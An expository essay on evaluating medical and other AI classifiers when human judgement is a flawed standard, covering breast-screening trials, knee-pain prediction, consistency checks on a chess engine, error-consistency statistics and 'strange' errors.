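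Over the next 27 months, the researchers counted late detections, meaning interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 26.1 per 1,000 women without the extra scan and 4.8 per 1,000 with it (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). Women whom the model had classed as low risk were not part of the randomised comparison, and their rate was just under 3 per 1,000.

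Radiologists had cleared all these women, so by the human standard all 4,555 flags were mistakes. Yet flagged women who had only ordinary screening had about nine times as many late detections as women with low scores. Extra MRI scans prevented many late detections, most likely because many of the tumours were already there and MRI found them while they were small. The scans could not have prevented so many if the model had only picked out women whose cancers would start later.

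At these rates, there were only about 20 late detections in all, but a fivefold difference between randomly assigned groups is hard to dismiss. Gudmundsson adds that only longer follow-up can show whether the women who had the extra scan are less likely to die of breast cancer.

### Finding more cancers and finding the right ones

A pathologist can confirm that a lump is cancer, but not that it would ever have harmed the patient. Finding a cancer that would never have done harm is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes the patient to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. If later diagnosis is the standard for judging the machine, each such finding counts as a success.

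*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI in breast screening, in which 105,934 Swedish women were randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. In the other, an AI program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with a program, rather than the program alone.

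According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. The panel considers finding the extra cancers a benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but a harmless cancer would probably also be small and not have spread.

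Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better test. They should be less common if AI finds dangerous tumours that radiologists would have missed. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference of 0.21 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.25, so it could easily be chance. The trial was designed only to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, since the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18.

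The result that sounds most impressive is that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity unchanged at 98.5%. To work out sensitivity, researchers need to know how many cancers there were to find, and they can count only the ones that came to light:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, with AI and 5.0/(5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%, without it. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, their rate would have stayed at 1.76, but sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and would have appeared even if all the extra ones were harmless.

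The trial found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but only 0.21 fewer between screenings. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 0.6. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Some would have been found then or years later, and others perhaps never.

Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, in which the abnormal cells have not yet spread out of the duct or lobule where they began. AI could still have been finding more in-situ cancers, which are a particular worry for overdiagnosis. Because they seldom cause symptoms, they seldom become interval cancers, so sensitivity for them is high whatever the radiologists do and has little room to rise.

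More follow-up can help settle the question. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, the group without AI should have more cancers at later screenings, and its total should catch up. If the extra cancers are harmless and would never have come to light, the gap will remain. Larger trials will also help. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a programme set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If AI helps read the mammograms of half of them, the standard error for a comparison of interval cancers would fall to about 0.1 per 1,000, small enough to detect a difference like the Swedish one.

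### Asking the patient about the knee

A cancer registry takes years to fill, but patients can report pain immediately. Researchers have used these reports to check how radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease in which the joint's cartilage wears away. Radiologists judge its severity from an X-ray, usually on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade, and poorer patients more than richer ones. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, this led some people to wonder whether the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress.

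That explanation assumes that the grade captures everything in the knee that hurts. Pierson, Leskovec and colleagues tested the assumption by training a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score, rather than the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that they trained the network on 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others, all of whom had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. They also trained it to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded.

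The label still came from a person, but that person was a patient reporting pain rather than someone judging the picture. A network trained to predict pain is rewarded for using anything in the image that goes with pain, whether or not a radiologist would notice it. Patients are also the authority on their own pain, so a normal-looking X-ray gives a radiologist no grounds for telling a patient that her sore knee doesn't hurt.

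The network predicted patients' reports 61% better than the traditional measures did, according to *Assessing Pain Research*. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, show that adjusting for the radiologists' grade shrank the gap between Black patients and others by 9%, while adjusting for the network's score shrank it by 43%. The network's score also explained twice as much of the gap by income as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education.

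A network could predict pain from an image of the knee even if the cause were elsewhere, so the slides' conclusion that predictable pain must be in the knee doesn't quite follow. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can predict a patient's recorded race from X-rays. If Black patients had more pain purely because of stress, a network that detected race in the image could predict more pain for them and account for much of the gap, without finding any cause of pain in the knee.

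Comparing each patient's two knees can separate these explanations, because the patient's race, income and stress are the same for both. If one knee hurts more and the network gives it the worse score, the score must reflect something about the knee itself. A patient who reports pain more readily than others will tend to do so for both knees, so the comparison also removes that source of error.

The choice of standard affects who can get treatment. In the slides' analysis of patients in severe pain, using the network's score instead of the radiologist's grade would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify. If the network is right about those knees, the usual grade has been keeping people from treatment because radiologists do not see or do not count the damage.

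### When no outcome will come

Sometimes no later event can test a machine's output, and acting on the output can prevent an event that would have. If a judge jails a suspect because a program predicts another crime, nobody will find out whether the suspect would have committed one. Similarly, if a doctor removes a suspicious growth, nobody will learn what it would have become.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose a test for such cases. Even if nobody knows the right answer to either of two questions, people may know how the two answers must be related. A program that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. In general, the researchers look for a relation *P* between inputs that guarantees a relation *Q* between the correct answers, and check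 whether the outputs of the program *f* obey it:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

If the outputs break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the test does not show which.

Researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It gives each position a value from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A grandmaster who disagrees with the value is probably wrong, so human judgement of the value can't serve as the standard. But even a beginner can see that if White and Black swap positions, and the turn to move is swapped too, the player to move has the same chances as before.

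The researchers mirrored 400,000 positions from a database of games in this way. The two values differed by more than 0.05 in about 1,600 of them (0.4%). They also generated 200,000 positions without pawns, where turning or flipping the board changes nothing, and compared several orientations of each. The values differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of these positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The program had more chances to fail on the second set because each position had several versions and such positions are rare in real games.

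The size of an inconsistency puts a lower limit on the error, even if no chess player knows the true value. Suppose the program values a position at 0.6 and its mirror image at 0.1. The true value is the same for both, so at least one of the outputs must be off by 0.25 or more, which is half the difference.

When Fluri and colleagues let the program examine eight times as many positions before answering, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. They also found failures on tasks where AI less clearly surpasses humans. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old language model, was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed *more* crimes.

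Consistency checks are good at finding errors, but passing one is weak evidence that there are none. A program that values every chess position at 0 would pass, even though its values don't distinguish winning positions from losing ones.

Hospitals could use similar checks on mammograms. A flipped image of a left breast looks like a right breast, and flipping does not add or remove a tumour, so the score should hardly change. Two images of the same breast taken minutes apart should also get nearly the same score. Varying the brightness might have exposed the fault behind two of the misplaced marks in Kim and colleagues' study. Comparing the two standard views of a breast is a weaker check, because some cancers are visible in only one of them.

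These checks need care, because people decide which changes shouldn't matter. In chess, the rules guarantee that the mirrored position is equivalent. With a scan, a change that nobody can see may still matter. Suppose an engineer requires the score to stay the same after a blur too slight for any radiologist to notice. A classifier that relies on a very fine but real sign of cancer that the blur removes would fail this check, and the engineer would be treating human eyesight as the standard again.

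## Comparing patterns of error and weighing the strange ones

Suppose a radiologist and a classifier each miss 20 cancers out of 100. Their accuracy is the same whether they miss the same 20 or have no misses in common, but the overlap is a clue to how they work. If they miss the same cancers, the same scans are probably difficult for both, and they may rely on similar features. If their misses do not overlap, each probably uses something the other does not.

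Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency. It applies an older statistic, Cohen's kappa (κ), to a record of which items each observer got right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. κ is 0 if they agree exactly that often, and 1 if they get exactly the same items wrong.

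### Why a better machine scores as less humanlike

Suppose a person names 80% of a set of pictures correctly and a machine names 95%. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77 of the pictures. Out of 1,000 pictures, the person would get 200 wrong and the machine 50, and about 10 pictures would be in both groups by chance.

Now suppose that 20 pictures are on both lists. Observed agreement is then 0.79, and κ is 0.02/0.23, or about 0.09. That looks like almost no agreement beyond chance, although there are twice as many shared errors as chance would produce.

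The two lists can share at most 50 pictures, if the machine fails only where the person also fails. Observed agreement is then 0.85, and κ is about 0.35. Two people who are each right 80% of the time and share only half their errors score slightly higher, at about 0.38. So a machine that is better than people cannot score as fully humanlike, however it works. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a machine that makes no errors has a κ of 0 with everyone who makes any.

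Klein and colleagues also explain that if two observers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's answers on 30% of the items and otherwise answers independently, κ will be about 0.3. When their accuracies differ, κ also depends on the difference. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using pictures that people get right about half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied answers whatever the machine's accuracy. This does not remove the ceiling on κ. A machine that is right on 95% of such pictures can have copied at most 10% of the person's answers, because copying more would have caused more errors.

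A high κ does not prove that two observers use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two programs that sort a list by different procedures and always produce the same result. Similar errors are necessary but not sufficient to show that two observers work alike.

### How wrong labels change the score

An answer counts as right if it matches the label, so errors in the labels distort κ. In the example above, suppose that 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and that the person and the machine both gave the true answer for those 20 pictures. Those answers would count as shared errors, and κ would rise from 0.09 to 0.19.

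Wrong labels can also make the machine look *less* like people. Suppose instead that 90 of the labels repeat the person's mistakes, as they might if other people with the same weaknesses wrote them. The person now seems to be right 89% of the time and the machine 86%, and κ falls to 0.04, although neither has changed an answer. If a hospital scores a classifier against radiologists' opinions, the classifier's detections of early cancers that radiologists miss will have the same effect, because they count as errors that no radiologist shares.

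### Do machines fail where people fail?

Researchers usually compare errors on pictures that someone has made harder to recognise, because people and machines make too few errors on clear ones. The difficulty of these pictures is hard to put on one scale. Nobody can say by looking at the settings whether a certain amount of blur is worse than a certain loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, solved this by using human accuracy as the scale. They took a public collection of photographs altered in 14 ways, including blur, noise and low contrast, which people had sorted into 16 categories. For each kind and strength of alteration, they calculated

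Δ = (mean score on altered pictures − mean score on unaltered pictures) / standard deviation on unaltered pictures

The score is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) for an accuracy of *a*. For example, if people average 90% on the unaltered pictures and 75% on blurred ones, and the standard deviation is 0.3, Δ is about −3.7. Any other alteration with the same Δ would count as equally hard for people, however different it looked.

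The values of Δ fell into four groups, from pictures that were about as easy as the originals to pictures on which people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues then compared people with 31 image classifiers and vision-language models. People were more consistent with one another than with almost all the models. People also became less consistent with one another as the pictures got harder, and they showed little agreement once the pictures were unrecognisable.

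That is what we should expect from guesswork, because luck determines which guesses are right. This also limits what we can learn from κ about features that people cannot perceive. If the right answer depends entirely on such a feature, people have to guess, so their κ with any machine will be close to zero whether the machine is always right or also guessing. Xu and colleagues sensibly leave the unrecognisable pictures out of their comparison of models.

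Before concluding that the models see differently from people, we have to allow for the ceiling on κ. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have similar accuracies, so their κ can be high, but a person and a model often have different accuracies. In Xu and colleagues' study, the models were usually more accurate than people on the easiest pictures, and some were much less accurate on the hardest. Either difference lowers the highest κ that a model and a person can reach.

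A second measure, misclassification agreement, avoids part of this problem. It measures how often two observers chose the same wrong answer on pictures they both got wrong, again allowing for chance. On moderately difficult pictures, several models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. So when these models failed on the same picture as a person, they often made the same mistake, such as taking a blurred cat for a dog. The two measures can also give different results for people. When contrast was very low, people tended to get the same pictures wrong but did not tend to give the same wrong answers. This supports the warning in *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* (2026) that coarse measures like error consistency can hide differences in how observers work.

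The ranking of the models depended on how hard the pictures were. The errors of convolutional networks, which build their answer from small patches of the picture, were more humanlike than those of vision transformers when the pictures were mildly altered, but less humanlike when they were severely altered. Transformers compare all parts of the picture with one another, and may depend less on the fine detail that severe blur removes. Vision-language models were among the most humanlike at both levels. A model that fails like people on slightly blurred scans may therefore fail differently from people on very blurred ones.

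The gap between people and models is better established than the ranking of the models. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed earlier results for 52 models on the same collection of photographs, the gap remained, but the uncertainty was too large to separate most models from their neighbours in the ranking. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval for κ was about 0.2 wide even with 400 pictures, and they advise using at least 1,000. Most of the models in both studies are small or several years old, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

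### Strange errors

An unusual pattern of errors does not by itself make a machine worse than a person, but some errors are so bizarre that people feel they should count for more. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who is almost always right about which photographs show cubes, but who occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that such a mistake should shake our confidence in Roger's other answers about cubes, despite his excellent score.

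In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) call an error strange if it results from a change that people either miss or consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find it wildly wrong. An attacker may have designed the change, as with the panda, but strange errors also happen by accident. Researchers have collected unaltered photographs for which a standard classifier gives absurd answers. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also imagine a program that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases and outputs "meningitis" for a patient with a brain tumour because of some obscure pattern in the scan.

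They doubt that an answer can be wildly wrong when only two answers are possible. A classifier that labels mammograms "cancer" or "clear" is therefore unlikely to make errors that are strange in their sense, even if a feature people cannot see misleads it.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs's main example compares an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 with a medical AI that is right in 990. The oncologist judges that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and the AI classifies her as ineligible. They argue that the AI's better record does not settle which judgement the hospital should follow. When we rely on a doctor, we can usually ignore what her errors are like because we make similar ones ourselves and know roughly how bad they get. We do not know this about a machine, so we also need to ask what kinds of errors it makes and how serious they are.

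They are right that a count of errors leaves out how serious they are, but the machine's errors would have to be much more serious than the doctor's for her to be preferable. She makes 50 errors for every 10 by the machine. If each of her errors does one unit of harm, the machine's errors would have to average more than five units. If nine of the machine's ten errors are like hers and only one is strange, the strange one would have to do more than 41 units of harm.

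On the same figures, if their errors are independent, the doctor and the machine disagree on about 59 cases in 1,000, and the machine is right in about 84% of those. Whether the hospital should follow the machine for the patient they disagree about still depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Giving chemotherapy to someone who cannot tolerate it may be worse than delaying it for someone who could have had it, or the reverse. That comparison concerns what happens to the patient, so it would be the same if the doctor and the machine had swapped answers.

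### Is strangeness itself a cost?

Strangeness does not make an error more severe, though the two are easy to confuse. A patient treated for meningitis while a tumour grows is no worse off if a machine made the mistake than if a doctor did. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) describe a program that looks for signs of "non-human" errors in a classifier's output and corrects them. For photographs of pets, they count confusing a cat with a dog as non-human. For skin lesions, they count confusing a malignant one with a benign one, though they acknowledge that people make some of these errors too. Their program reduced these skin-lesion errors by 34.1%. The reduction is valuable because the errors are dangerous, and it would be just as valuable if every dermatologist made them.

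A strange error can still matter indirectly. The machine's record of 990 in 1,000 comes from particular patients and scanners. If an irrelevant detail can produce a wild error, the machine may be relying on something that will be different at the next hospital, where its accuracy could be much lower. A software update that added such a detail to every scan could also cause hundreds of errors in a day, whereas a doctor's unusual lapses usually affect one patient at a time. A strange error is therefore a reason to test the machine more widely before relying on its record.

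Strange errors can also be easier to catch. Anyone who can see the cube will reject "hippopotamus", but a checker may well accept a mistake she would have made herself. This advantage disappears when the checker does not know the right answer, as with the brain tumour, where both diagnoses may look plausible.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs also argue that the people who build a machine may not be to blame for harm caused by its strange errors, because they can study how often it fails but cannot foresee what those errors will be. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore recommend ways of compensating patients without requiring proof of fault. Developers and hospitals can still be at fault for careless testing, or for hiding from patients that such errors occur.

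### A limit on strangeness

Humphreys proposed that a machine should count as reliable only if its errors never get too strange. Scientists would first agree on a measure of how different two answers are, based on their own judgements of similarity. They would then choose a limit, δ, and accept a machine *g* only if there is no input *X* for which

distance(*g*(*X*), the accurate answer for *X*) > δ

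Most people would judge that calling a hippopotamus an elephant stays within the limit and that calling a cube a hippopotamus exceeds it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider using the same rule to decide which medical systems hospitals may use, and raise two objections to doing so.

Nobody can know that a machine satisfies the rule, because the rule covers every possible input and testers can try only some of them. Suppose a machine makes no strange errors on 10,000 test scans. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 strange errors in a programme that reads a million scans a year. In practice, the rule amounts to testing thoroughly and rejecting machines that have already made strange errors, which careful developers do anyway.

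The other objection is that the rule could force a hospital to reject an accurate machine that occasionally makes strange errors in favour of a less accurate one that never does. If the hospital had to choose between the two records in the chemotherapy example, it would accept 50 errors to avoid 10.

How different two diseases seem to doctors is also a poor measure of distance. Diseases that seem similar can need opposite treatments, and diseases that seem unrelated may need the same one. A hospital would do better to base the limit on the harm of confusing two answers. It still could not test every input, but it would at least be limiting the harm it cares about.

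Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* suggests penalising a system more during training for mistakes that people find less intelligible. This could work where people can recognise a mistake. But if the raters judge only by what they can see in a scan, a correct output based on an invisible sign of cancer will look like an especially unintelligible mistake, so the largest penalties will fall on the outputs that radiologists most need.

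Rathkopf and Heinrichs hope that a theory of artefacts like the one Buckner calls for would help engineers anticipate strange errors. HLRS's blog reply, *The strangest error*, doubts that such a theory is possible and predicts that engineers who eliminate one strange error will find another in its place. Even if so, engineers can still trace individual errors to their causes, as they did with the checkerboard patterns in generated pictures.

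### Mistaking an unfamiliar method for incompetence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against the kind of reasoning that takes a machine's absurd mistake as evidence that its successes don't reflect real ability. They describe two ways researchers can underrate a language model by treating people as the standard.

One error, called "auxiliary oversight", is to mistake poor performance for a lack of competence. Firestone described the same error for vision. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few worked examples first, they did as well as people or better.

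Researchers may also dismiss a *success* because the machine achieved it in an unhumanlike way, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism". Suppose a network adds numbers correctly by a procedure that no person uses. If it has only memorised a long list of sums, it will fail on sums outside the list, which is a good reason to deny that it can add. But if its procedure works for new sums, it can add, even though people do it differently. The classifier that uses a faint texture should likewise be judged by whether its method works on new cases.

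Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thinking is the only suitable standard for language models, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learn from text that people wrote. They accept that research must start from human abilities, because those are the ones we know how to describe. But they argue that researchers should use these abilities to guide the search without requiring them, since otherwise a machine that lacked them would fail by definition. This reply is even stronger for mammograms, where a biopsy provides a standard that does not depend on how anyone thinks.

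Rathkopf co-wrote both this warning and the account of strange error, and the two are compatible. A strange error shows that a machine's method can fail in ways people would not expect, but not that the method usually fails or succeeds only by luck. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. If so, neither a system's best answer nor its worst is a good guide to the rest.

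### When likeness to people is the goal

Some researchers build machines in order to understand people, and for them an unhumanlike error is a failure even if the machine's answer is true. A model of human vision that reports the lines of the Müller-Lyer figure as equal is correct about the lines but fails as a model, because people see them as unequal. Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency, measured by κ, to test CORnet-S, a network whose designers had described it as the best current model of part of the primate visual system. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, its average κ with people was 0.07, the same as for an ordinary network, ResNet-50, so any similarity to a brain had not made its errors more humanlike. Pairs of people averaged 0.33, while the two networks had a κ of 0.71 with each other.

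Likeness to people is also the goal when a machine stands in for them, for example to predict which road signs drivers will misread or how the public will judge a moral dilemma. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 language models on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning, such as judging how much blame someone deserves for an accident. They measured how well each model's average answers predicted people's, using *R*², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The best models reached 0.59 on text experiments and 0.43 on video experiments. People's answers predicted other people's with an *R*² of 0.93 and 0.92 respectively.

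A model might match people's answers poorly because it reasons better than they do. Wu and colleagues found no sign of this in the 11 experiments for which the original papers reported accuracy. People averaged 79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, and the model's answers were more humanlike in the experiments where it did better relative to people. However, this is a small sample, and the model was not generally better than people in it, so the results cannot show what would happen if it were. Many of the other experiments have no correct answer apart from what people think, so a model that departs from human judgement on them cannot be right.

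Xu and colleagues argue that humanlike errors make a machine easier to trust because people can predict them. A radiologist who knows that a classifier struggles with the same dense tissue as she does will know when to be careful, but she is also less likely to notice when it fails there. Suppose she makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the classifier makes 10. If all 10 are among her 50, both are wrong in 10 cases, and their agreement hides all the classifier's errors. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only about one case in 2,000, and almost every error by either of them produces a disagreement that someone can investigate.

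Predictable errors are therefore most useful when a person has to decide in advance which cases to give to the machine, and independent errors when both judge every case. A hospital that wants to find the cancers its radiologists miss has no reason to seek a high κ between them and the classifier, because at a κ of 1 the classifier would miss all the same cancers.
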